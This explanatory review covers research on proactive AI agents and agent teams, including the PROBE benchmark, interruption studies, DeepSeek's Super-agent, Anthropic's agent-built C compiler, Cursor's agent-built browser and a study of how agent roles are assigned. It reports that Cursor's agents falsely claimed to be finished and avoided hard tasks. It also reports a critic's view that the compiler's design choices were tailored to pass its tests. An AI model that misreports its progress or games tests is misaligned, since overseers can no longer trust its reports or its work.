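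Models had more trouble with the details of an action than with choosing its type. Once a model had identified the problem, only about 10% of its remaining errors came from picking the wrong action. When models chose the right action and still failed, they had left out something critical in 65% to 80% of cases and filled in something incorrectly in 35% to 46%. For example, an agent might correctly choose to send a reminder but address it to the wrong colleague or leave out the date.

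The models in the table received all the documents at once. Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent frameworks that had to find documents using a database query tool and semantic search. All three ran on GPT-5-mini, which scored close to GPT-5 when given all the documents. With the search tools, the best framework scored 0.11 for resolution, and the other two 0.06 and 0.05.

This result is probably the most important one for a real company, whose records would not fit into any model's input. Searching is hard when a request like "find out what is going wrong" gives the agent no search terms, unlike "find the invoice from March". Reflexion, one of the three frameworks, graded its own attempts and tried again when the grade was low, yet it had the lowest score. Checking an answer helps little if the agent never found the relevant emails. However, the frameworks were older designs,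 only lightly adapted, so a purpose-built harness might do much better.

#### How far the scores can be trusted

A language model graded the identifications and the details of the actions. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human graders 81% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 85% of the time. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a score of 0.40 from 0.11, but not 0.42 from 0.43.

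Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science also tried 25 cases each. The full cases were too long for them, so they got versions of about 1,000 tokens with the irrelevant documents removed. They averaged 0.71 for identification and 0.67 for resolution, and one of them scored only 0.46 for identification. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because the people had a far easier version. They do suggest that some cases are ambiguous even without the irrelevant documents, and that a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

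The larger limitation is that every case contains a bottleneck, so the agent is never right to stay silent. An ordinary working day may contain nothing that needs an agent's help. If a real bottleneck turned up on one day in four, and an agent with the best PROBE score made one proposal every day, at most one proposal in ten would be completely right. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that working out when to act remains unsolved. They also assume that a single action fixes each problem and that the user's circumstances don't change.

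All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what agents can do now. Newer tests address some of the gaps. *TIDE* (2026) covers discovering several problems at once, whereas PROBE hides one in each case. *ProactBench* (2026) distinguishes the points in a conversation at which an assistant might go beyond the request, and varies how the user communicates. *HALO* (October 2026), an evaluation of proactive agents that cites models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, also cites AgentAbstain, a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act. PROBE doesn't test this ability, which may matter more to a busy team than a few extra points of recall.

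### What happens when an assistant interrupts

Measuring the burden a suggestion places on the person receiving it requires studying people at work, because a benchmark can only show whether the suggestion was correct. Most of this research is about programming, where an assistant can watch someone write code and offer help without being asked.

*Need Help?* (2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant, which waits for questions, with several versions that made unprompted suggestions. People tended to pass more test cases (automatic checks that a program gives the right output) with every proactive version than with chat, although the effect varied by task. One version waited less time before making suggestions, so it showed far more of them. Participants were easily distracted by these suggestions, and they generally preferred a proactive assistant to chat only in the versions that interrupted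 less. Test results alone would not have revealed that people disliked the more frequent suggestions and might well have switched them off.

In another experiment, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions on which a programming agent took the initiative. The programmer engaged with the agent in 53.3% of them and ignored or didn't notice it in 34.7%, while 12.1% were disruptive. Engagement includes replying to the agent's message as well as using its code, so the acceptance rate for actual changes was probably lower. Engagements outnumbered disruptions by about 4.4 to 1. If ignored messages did no harm, the agent was useful overall as long as an average disruption did less than about 4.4 times as much harm as an average engagement did good. It is hard to say whether that was the case, because losing your place in difficult code can waste far more time than a small suggestion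 saves.

Timing made a large difference. Programmers engaged with proposals most often after they had changed several lines at once (73.1%), written a comment (69.2%) or run the program (66.7%). Other signals, such as selecting a few lines of code, were harder to interpret. People select code to ask about it or just while reading, so the agent sometimes misjudged what they wanted.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested a proactive assistant in its own software with 15 professional developers over five working days. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports 229 interventions, about three per developer per day, all about code quality. Developers accepted suggestions more readily just after a commit, when they had saved a finished set of changes, than in the middle of a task. They took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret a well-timed proactive suggestion,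 compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had asked for.

The speed difference is encouraging, but it compares requested help only with proactive suggestions that arrived at a good moment, which biases the comparison in favor of proactive help. People may also ask for help with harder questions, and those answers take longer to read no matter who starts the conversation. The study also lasted only five days, and an assistant that is interesting at first can become irritating after a few weeks.

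Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reacted similarly. They judged a suggestion's timing more by whether it matched what they were trying to do at that moment than by which event had triggered it. This fits the programming results if an event is only a clue to someone's intention, since a commit is a good clue that a person has finished something and a cursor movement is a poor one.

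The writing tool showed its suggestions as small icons at the side of the page, which faded if the writer ignored them. Participants found this unintrusive. Bad suggestions shown this way do almost no harm, so the assistant can be wrong more often. The drawback is that writers can also miss good suggestions. That is acceptable for a better turn of phrase, but not for a warning that a report due on Monday has no usable data.

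### An agent that starts work from events

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has tried a different way to limit the burden of false alarms. Its agent does the work first and reports it only if it has something to show. On October 31, 2026, the company published the design of this system, Super-agent, and a research prototype. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026), the aim stated in the manual is to "take as little human attention as possible" while providing as much value as possible.

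*DeepSeek 提出 Super-agent 架构设计*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes DeepSeek's proposed Super-agent architecture. Group chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, code review comments and automatic software test results can all trigger the agent. Simple rules first discard obviously irrelevant events, and a language model then decides whether any of the rest deserve action. This part, called the router, also handles all conversation with people and gives each job to a separate worker, which reports back to it. A separate watchdog agent checks whether the workers are making real progress and whether they are drifting from their objective.

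An agent at DeepSeek reads developers' group chats. When somebody mentions a bug, the agent tries to reproduce it and find a fix, working in the background without being asked. It submits the fix if it can confirm the bug and the fix is simple, and otherwise sends nothing. A failed attempt therefore uses computing time without taking anyone's attention, and a successful one gives the reviewer a finished code change that other people can test.

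The rule probably deprives DeepSeek of some useful information. A bug that the agent has reproduced but can't easily fix is often worth reporting, since reproducing a fault can take a developer hours. Under this rule the agent doesn't report such a bug, and harder problems are the most likely to go unreported.

The version DeepSeek released to the public is more restrained. Clubic's *Plus besoin de solliciter l'IA à chaque étape, DeepSeek expérimente un agent* reports that the agent acts only when someone asks or when a written team rule authorises it, and keeps each chat reply to 100 words. Veja's *Conhece a IA proativa?* reports that, by default, the agent watches the messages and logs which tasks it would have taken on, without doing them.

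Before letting an agent start tasks it chose itself, a team could test its choices by having it only log them for a month. Someone would then mark each logged task as worthwhile or not, which gives the precision of the agent's choices. Comparing the log with the problems people actually dealt with that month gives a rough measure of recall. The test wouldn't interrupt anyone, but it also wouldn't show whether the agent could do the work properly.

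DeepSeek's own tests covered how Super-agent handles requested work, not whether its unrequested proposals are useful. Its engineers simulated a group chat with about 300 messages, about 20 of which were requests for work, and ran each set-up five times. Super-agent completed 95% of the tasks within 15.7 minutes, compared with 29.5 minutes for a single agent handling everything in one conversation. According to IT之家, DeepSeek cautions that these artificial tests measure scheduling and coordination, not how well the agent performs each task.

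In these accounts of the design and its tests, DeepSeek doesn't report how many fixes its internal agent submitted unasked, or how many of those the developers merged. DeepSeek must have those numbers, since the agent submits its fixes as pull requests and the code repository records what happens to each one. The design could plausibly reduce interruptions, but without the numbers nobody outside the company can tell how often the agent's unrequested fixes are useful.

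Other companies sell similar features. Veja reports that since May, Devin, a coding agent from the American company Cognition, has been able to follow work channels, investigate reported problems and prepare fixes without being asked each time. The evidence is a customer's account of finding completed investigations in its channel. This account again leaves out the investigations that nobody needed.

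### Noticing a problem and proposing a direction

Nearly all of this evidence concerns problems that already exist, such as a bug that a colleague has mentioned in a chat or a late file sitting in an inbox. PROBE makes this part of its definition of a bottleneck, which must be "critically important to the individual, actionable, and identifiable through a finite set of documents". The test can be marked because its makers put the answer in those documents.

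An agent with a standing objective may also propose something that no document contains. The complaints agent might suggest that the company let customers collect parcels from local shops, or stop selling a heavy mixer that couriers keep damaging. These proposals start from known facts but would change what the company does, and nobody can check them by looking up the right answer. PROBE scores are only indirect evidence of how good such proposals are. An agent that can't work out why a file is late probably won't give good advice on strategy, but an agent with a high score may still give poor advice.

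These proposals are also harder to evaluate. A team can carry out the ones it accepts and see what happens, but it rarely finds out whether it was wrong to reject the others. Recall has no clear meaning, because nobody can list all the good directions the agent might have suggested. Researchers who test agents' ideas for new studies have the same difficulty. If a team compares the agent's proposals with those of its own members, it could at least hide who wrote each one and have managers rate them before any work begins. That would reduce bias for or against the agent, although the ratings would still only be predictions of how useful the work will be.

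A mistaken proposal for a new direction can also waste much more time than a mistaken bug report. A bad bug report takes up four minutes of the support manager's time, because she can see fairly quickly that it is wrong. A bad direction wastes little time if she rejects it, but if it is convincing and she accepts it, her team could lose months.

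## A C compiler and a web browser built by agents that chose their own tasks

In software projects, automatic tests can often show within minutes whether a change worked, which limits the damage from a badly chosen task. In early 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, each used a software project to see how long a group of agents could keep choosing its own work. A person wrote the objective and started the run. The agents then proposed the tasks, carried them out and added the results to a shared codebase, without anyone approving individual tasks.

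Anthropic and Cursor each used agents to produce a large program that partly worked. At Anthropic, agents without a leader picked their own tasks for two weeks. Cursor tried a similar arrangement, soon dropped it, and ended up with separate planners and workers.

### Sixteen agents and a folder of locks

Anthropic's project was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, describes asking 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. He meant the project to test what the model could just barely do.

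Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code and no internet access. A short script ran the agent in an endless loop. The prompt described what to build and asked the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Whenever a session ended, the script started another with the same prompt, so an agent couldn't end the project by declaring it finished. (One did end its own loop by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it.)

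A typical session went like this:

1. The agent reads the notes and the current code, and picks a task.
2. It claims the task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If another agent has just claimed the same task, git, the software that stores the shared code, forces the later one to pick something else.
3. It does the work in its own copy, merges in whatever the other agents have changed meanwhile, and sends the result to the shared codebase.
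4. It deletes the lock file, and the script starts a fresh session.

Carlini built no other way for the agents to communicate. No agent assigned work to the others or managed an overall plan, and agents usually chose what he calls the "next most obvious" problem.

At the start of each session, the agent had to learn the state of the project from files. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes and update them often. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a running list of failed fixes and remaining tasks. Unlike the notes, the locks recorded only current work. Once an agent deleted its lock, nothing in the folder showed that the task was done.

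In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured duplicated work in a simulation of 32 agents with a fixed pool of tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated something another agent had already finished. Locks alone only reduced this to 64%. Locks combined with a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero, and the agents completed 8 distinct tasks per round, compared with 3.84 under locks alone. The simulated agents were simple scripts, not language models, and Sarkar also built the coordination software in the test, so real projects would give different percentages. The mechanism is still plausible because two agents can respect every lock and do the same job an hour apart. In Carlini's project, a newly passing test probably showed agents that a job was done.

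### Tests as a source of tasks

Carlini let the agents decide how to reach the goal, but he controlled the tests that measured their progress, and most of his own effort went into them. He collected good compiler test suites, wrote checks that open-source programs would build, and watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. The tests had to be nearly perfect, he writes, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

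Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents' limitations. Thousands of lines of output would have filled the model's input with useless text, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the details in a file. The agents also couldn't tell the time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could notice when a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered the whole set.

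The failing tests served as a to-do list. Each one described a small job with a clear end, and agents could fix hundreds of them without waiting for each other. When the compiler passed 99% of the suite, the agents moved on to compiling small open-source programs, such as the database SQLite, and again each could take a different one.

Some work never appears on a list like this, because a program can pass every test while containing three copies of the same function. Carlini therefore gave a few agents standing roles. One merged duplicate code, and others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it produced, its overall design and its documentation. These agents worked much like the owners on a roster, so the team wasn't completely flat.

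### One bug for sixteen agents

The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The test suite had contained hundreds of separate problems, but compiling the kernel was a single huge one. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The locks didn't help, presumably because a second agent had nothing else to claim.

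Carlini got the work moving again with GCC, a mature C compiler that he could treat as correct. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler had not triggered the bug. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

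Suppose, for example, that the agents' compiler handles 64 files and exactly one of them triggers a bug. The agent gives 32 of the files back to GCC and rebuilds the kernel. If the kernel now works, the bad file is among those 32. If it still fails, the bad file is in the other half. Halving the group each time finds the file in six builds. Another agent with a different random selection will usually find a different bug, so the agents again have separate things to fix.

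Towards the end, some pairs of files worked separately but failed when the agents' compiler compiled both. Finding those pairs required delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed for the failure remain.

Carlini, not the agents, came up with the comparison. The agents could choose any task, and reorganising the work would have been the most valuable one, but they kept choosing the next obvious bug. Choosing this way made it hard for each agent to notice that the others were working on the same bug.

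### How good the compiler was

In two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each. They produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The compiler has serious defects. Starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, requires 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The compiler can't build some projects, and even with every optimisation on, its code is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation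 off.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes. He then tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviews the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compares it to the early work of "a strong undergraduate team" and considers that remarkable. He found nothing new in its design, which follows the textbooks and closely resembles LLVM and GCC, both of which he says were in the model's training data. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture.

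Lattner mainly criticizes several design choices that seem meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and says its public bug list appears to support this. This is a drawback of using tests as the to-do list, because an agent that looks for failing tests has little reason to look for problems nobody thought to test.

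### Cursor's four designs for a team of agents

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser as a side project in late 2025. He describes his early attempts with single agents in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of what it was doing and often announced success far too early. He then had an agent map out the major pieces of work and started separate agents on them by hand. This was faster, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was following instructions more precisely, so Cursor switched to OpenAI's models and built a harness for larger groups of agents.

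Its first design gave every agent equal status. Each agent read a shared file that showed who was doing what, chose a task and recorded its choice there. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three and spent most of their time waiting.

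Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, and the system rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but Lin reports a deeper problem in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*: the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. No agent took responsibility for the hard parts or for making the whole browser work.

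The next design separated the roles. A planner laid out the approach and the deliverables. An executor was solely responsible for completing the plan and created tasks for workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. The agents coordinated much better, but the slowest worker limited the speed of each round. The planner also did all its planning in advance, so an agent that headed in a bad direction often couldn't correct itself until the next round.

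Cursor therefore dropped the planner and let the executor plan as it went. To prevent drift, it told agents to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to the end, to summarise when their input filled up, and to question their assumptions. Because agents seemed fairly good at finishing what they were told to do, Cursor dropped the judge as well. The executor now had to plan, do research, create tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, stopped running other agents, wrote code itself, created only a few narrow tasks and claimed to be done when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

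In the final design, a root planner owns the whole objective and writes no code. When a part of the project is big enough, the root planner creates a subplanner that owns only that part, and subplanners can create their own subplanners. A worker takes one task, does it in its own copy of the codebase, and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a single report of what it did, including any concerns, surprises and departures from the task. The planner reads the reports and decides what to propose next, so the plan changes as the work proceeds.

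These workers know almost nothing about the rest of the project, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to let every agent read widely. The two approaches are compatible if context matters mainly for choosing work. A planner has to know the state of the project to propose a sensible task, but a worker with a well-specified task often doesn't. However, without that context a worker can't tell when its task has become pointless, so a planner with outdated information may waste many workers' time.

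In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the developer Simon Willison interviewed Lin about the browser, which is called FastRender. Lin showed him a group of agents working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The group had nine planners, with 111 tasks under way and 232 finished. Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running across several machines at the peak. Once the agents had started, people could stop the run but could not redirect them.

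The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week. To get this speed, Cursor had removed one more role, an integrator that checked and merged all changes. Changes from hundreds of workers had to go through the integrator, so it became a bottleneck, much like the locked file in the first design.

### Outside assessments of the browser

Cursor announced the browser on January 14, 2026, with a video and a link to the code. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly.

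Cursor soon released a newer snapshot with build instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own site were legible and looked mostly right, with some badly placed icons and a garbled tab name. Both reports can be true, since Cursor had deliberately let agents leave small errors for others to fix. But people had reason to doubt the browser while nobody outside the company could run it.

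Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates more than 3 million lines of the browser's code at 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm gave the architecture 2.1 stars because the parts depend on each other too closely, and it estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. It didn't test how well the browser displays pages. It also sells tools for managing code quality, so it benefits if AI-written code looks risky. But it used the same scoring model that it applies to other companies' software, which gives the comparison some value.

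Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said of the browser that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin had wanted to study how agents work together and never intended people to use the browser.

It is harder to tell whether hundreds of agents achieved much more than one would have. Later in January, Willison (2026) described another browser project in which one engineer, working with one agent, produced a solid basic renderer in three days and 20,000 lines of code. That engineer steered the agent, and the two browsers may well differ in what they can do. Still, the browser from Cursor's swarm clearly wasn't 150 times as useful, though the swarm wrote at least 150 times as much code.

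A later experiment at Cursor shows that such counts can be misleading. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an older version of the harness with a redesigned one on the same job, rebuilding SQLite. In one pair of runs, the old harness made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new one's rate. It also accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes to the same code, and Cursor had to pause it. In another pair, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Many of the browser's 1,000 commits an hour may likewise have undone other agents' work.

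### What the browser's instructions left out

Nobody could correct a run halfway, so the opening instructions had to state everything Cursor wanted. Lin's lessons about writing these instructions come from watching the agents, without published counts or controlled tests, but many of the lessons are based on specific mistakes.

The agents' early instructions were to implement the official web standards and fix bugs, and they worked in depth on obscure features that few websites use. This was a reasonable reading of the instructions, because the standards describe rare features as carefully as common ones and a browser needs both to implement them. Lin had wanted the agents to put important features first but had not told them how to recognise one. He also had not mentioned speed, and the agents neglected it until he added explicit instructions and time limits.

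The agents also used existing software libraries in a browser that Cursor wanted built from scratch. One agent added QuickJS, an engine for running JavaScript (the language behind interactive web pages), because other agents were still writing the browser's own engine and it needed one in the meantime. A human engineer might do the same, but would probably ask first. In a later run, Cursor stated which libraries the agents must not use, which solved the problem.

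The most surprising lesson was that the planners produced only a few tasks when the instructions asked for "many tasks", but became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Asking for that many probably works because Cursor's workers can try a task without using anyone's time. The same instruction would burden the support manager in the complaints example, because an agent with seven good ideas would have to send her at least 13 weaker ones.

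Lin found that prohibitions worked better than reminders. For example, telling agents "No TODOs, no partial implementations" had more effect than reminding them to finish. When given long checklists, agents concentrated on the listed items and neglected everything else. An objective can therefore be too specific as well as too vague, and Lin found it hard to get the balance right.

Cursor at first required the code to be completely correct before every commit, which pushed workers outside their scope. If one agent introduced a small error, the others couldn't commit their own work until somebody fixed it, so they abandoned their tasks to repair unrelated code. Many agents tried to fix the same error and overwrote each other's changes. Almost the same thing happened to Carlini's agents when they tried to compile the Linux kernel.

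Cursor dropped the rule and accepted a small, steady number of errors. It suggested that an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before each release. Carlini instead made his checks stricter. The number of agents may explain the difference. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single mistake can block hundreds of workers. With 16 agents, a mistake blocks at most 15 others, and the stricter checks are worth the longer wait.

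In the later SQLite system, Cursor explicitly allowed agents to do some work outside their scope. An agent that thinks a central part of the code needs changing can make a small, focused change there and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code read the comment and adapt. This suits software because version control can reverse a bad change, whereas the refunds in the complaints example would be much harder to take back.

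Cursor also restored a human role when it turned the research into a product. According to Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents*, the commercial version proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it before writing any code. The user can then catch a misunderstood objective while it is still easy to fix. Approving a plan takes far less time than approving every task, though it can't cover tasks that the agents propose later.

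### Why equal agents succeeded on one project and failed on the other

The most likely explanation is that Carlini's agents had a ready list of tasks and Cursor's didn't. Carlini's agents could see what remained to be done from hundreds of failing tests, each of which was a separate job with a clear end. Such a list also counteracts a preference for easy work, because as agents fix the easy failures, the remaining ones are increasingly hard. Without such a list, an agent improving a half-built browser can always find another small, safe change to make.

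The agents' trouble with the Linux kernel supports this explanation. As far as Carlini reports, the model, the loop and the number of agents stayed the same, but the agents got in each other's way when they no longer had separate problems. They recovered when the comparison with GCC gave them separate problems again. This evidence is imperfect because the kernel was also harder than the earlier programs, and the GCC comparison helped agents locate bugs as well as divide them up. It is still better evidence than a comparison of the two companies' projects, which differ in many ways.

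| | Carlini's compiler | Cursor's equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 |
| Project | A C compiler | A web browser |
| Number of agents | 16, a few with special roles | 20 in the reported slowdown |
| How agents claimed tasks | A separate lock file for each task | One shared file for everyone |
| Main guide to what was missing | Failing tests, then programs that didn't build | Web standards, screenshots and compiler errors |

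The number of agents probably matters least, since 16 and 20 are so close. The locks matter more. If one of Carlini's agents crashed, it left one task locked, but a crash at Cursor could hold up all the agents, and no list of tests would have prevented that. However, Cursor's agents kept avoiding hard tasks after it replaced the locks, so the locks can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of model could also explain a good deal. Carlini had tried the same project with Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6, and the resulting compiler couldn't compile any large program. Lin found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer. Neither of them compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 on equal terms, so a stronger model might have made Cursor's first design work.

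The projects themselves differ too. Compilers have a standard structure that textbooks teach, and Carlini's agents had most of it from the first major commit, so they could work on separate parts early. Browsers do have existing test suites, and before Cursor's announcement Willison had predicted that these would be the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Lin also had the agents compare screenshots with a correct image, but when a screenshot looks wrong, an agent still has to work out which of several parts to fix.

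Cursor's SQLite experiment shows that agents can work without a list of tests if something else, such as a planner, divides the work. Cursor gave its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and withheld the original code, the tests and internet access. The planners turned the manual into tasks, and Cursor graded the result on a large test suite that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the redesigned harness passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and every version later reached 100%.

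This result needs some caution because SQLite's code is public and widely used, so the models had probably seen much of it in training. The Decoder also reports that SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor, and one of the models compared was SpaceX's own Grok 4.5. But hiding the tests is a good safeguard against the weakness that Lattner found in the compiler, because agents can't tailor their code to tests they haven't been told about.

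Planners alone weren't enough either. The old harness also had planners, and with the same models it reached between 11% and 77%. Planners that didn't know about each other built the same component in different ways, and one run ended up with three SQL packages. In the new version, planners make the design decisions, record them in shared documents, and make sure that no two of them are deciding the same question. Anthropic recommends written decisions like these for teams of people and agents, but here only agents read them.

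Both harnesses in the SQLite experiment used planners, so it can't show whether equal agents would have succeeded. A direct test would have 20 equal agents work on the same browser in two runs, with the same model and a separate lock for each task. In one run they would get a list of failing browser tests, and in the other only the written standards. If the agents with the list took on the hard problems and the others kept making small, safe changes, the list would explain the difference.

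## An experiment on assigned and self-chosen roles

The compiler and browser projects differed in too many ways to show whether agents do better with assigned roles or with roles they choose. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tried to isolate that question by giving groups of agents the same tasks and model and varying the protocol, which sets who picks each agent's role and what the agent can see beforehand.

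The tasks imitate work in a large organisation and come in four levels of difficulty. An easy one might be a security review of a single piece of software. A third-level task, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, has 10 to 20 steps and draws on at least three fields. At the fourth level, the people involved want incompatible things and no single answer is correct. For example, a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director might disagree over resources.

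### Four protocols

Dochkina tested eight protocols and reports detailed results for four of them. Suppose the kitchen appliance company asks four agents to plan the recall of a faulty kettle.

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and assigns the others their roles, say the legal notice, the customer letter and the collection of the kettles. They then work at the same time.
- Sequential: the agents act one after another in a fixed order. Each reads what the earlier agents have finished, then picks its own role or declines to take part.
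- Broadcast: all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, read each other's announcements, and make a final choice.
- Shared: all the agents choose at once, without knowing what the others are choosing. They can only consult a record of the roles agents took on earlier tasks.

A separate language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and actionability (how ready it was for practical use). The quality score is the total divided by the maximum of 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1:

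*Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16*

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | Pilot score | Score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, after reading finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after reading intentions | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | Each agent, from past roles only | 0.503 | Not reported |

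The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, and its scores average the two hardest levels. The later test used 16 agents on third-level tasks only, so a score in one column can't be compared with a score in the other. The two headline claims come from different columns:

- 0.724 / 0.503 = 1.44, so Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared in the pilot.
- 0.875 / 0.767 = 1.14, so Sequential scored 14% higher than Coordinator with Claude.

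Percentages are hard to interpret here because the scale starts at 0.25 instead of 0. In the judge's raw points, the teams of Claude agents averaged 14.0 out of 16 under Sequential and 12.3 under Coordinator, a difference of less than half a point per criterion. The gap in the pilot was larger, at 11.6 points against 8.0, or nearly one point per criterion.

The paper's title overstates the case against hierarchy. Only the Sequential groups did better without a coordinator. In the pilot, Coordinator beat Shared by 27% and Broadcast by 25%, so a group that dropped its coordinator and let everyone choose at once would have done worse. Cursor's flat design also failed, though partly for other reasons.

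### Was it the free choice or the finished work?

Dochkina attributes the result to what each agent knows when it chooses. Under Shared, three of the four kettle agents might all write the customer letter, because none can see that another has started it. Announcements help only partly, because two agents that both announce the letter may both switch to the legal notice. A coordinator avoids this duplication, but its plan depends on one agent's judgement before any work exists. Under Sequential, the second agent reads the finished letter and can pick something still missing. She compares this to a sports draft, in which each team knows all the previous picks when it chooses.

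The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Unlike the coordinator's workers, the Sequential agents both chose their own roles and read what earlier agents had produced. An agent that reads earlier work can correct mistakes in it and keep the whole answer consistent, whoever chose its role. The experiment lacked a group whose coordinator assigned the roles but whose agents still worked in turn and read each other's results. If such a group also scored 0.875, the freedom to choose roles would not have raised the Sequential agents' score.

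The low scores for Shared and Broadcast give that explanation some support, since those agents also chose their own roles. A count of duplicated roles under each protocol would have tested it more directly, but Dochkina doesn't give one. She reports that eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, which she takes as evidence that agents reinvent their specialisation for each task. But different names, such as "security reviewer" and "security auditor", can describe the same work.

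Working in turn is also slow. With 16 agents, Sequential makes 16 model calls one after another, while Coordinator makes 17 but runs 16 of them at the same time. If each call took a minute, Sequential would take 16 minutes and Coordinator about two. Dochkina suggests letting small batches of agents work in parallel, with each batch reading the results of earlier ones, but hasn't tested this yet.

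### A reversal with GLM-5

In a separate test with eight agents, Dochkina compared fixed roles with a "free-form" arrangement in which the agents organised themselves. With fixed roles, the Claude agents and those running GLM-5, an open-source model, both scored 0.574. Without fixed roles, Claude's score rose 3.5% to 0.594, while GLM-5's fell 9.6% to 0.519. She concludes that self-organisation helps only when agents are capable enough to judge their own competence, reason through many steps and follow the protocol precisely.

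The evidence for the threshold is weak. It consists of small differences for two models, and she gives no significance test for either. GLM-5 also did well when it chose its roles under Sequential, scoring 0.800 against 0.713 under Coordinator, a gain of 12.2%, and she counts it among the strong models in that comparison. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, also did better under Sequential in the pilot. A more cautious reading is that GLM-5 could choose a role sensibly when it had finished work to look at, and had trouble when it had less information.

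Her explanation of why weaker models fail has a similar problem. She writes that models below the threshold abstain too often and leave parts of a task undone, but GLM-5 abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

### Testing the result

Sequential outperformed Coordinator on third-level tasks with all three models Dochkina tried (by 12.4% with DeepSeek v3.2), with 120 tasks per model. That makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out errors that affect every run in the same way. The judge is the most likely source of such errors. No person graded the solutions, and Dochkina acknowledges that language models may favour long answers. If agents that build on each other's work write longer solutions, some of the 14% advantage could be due to their length.

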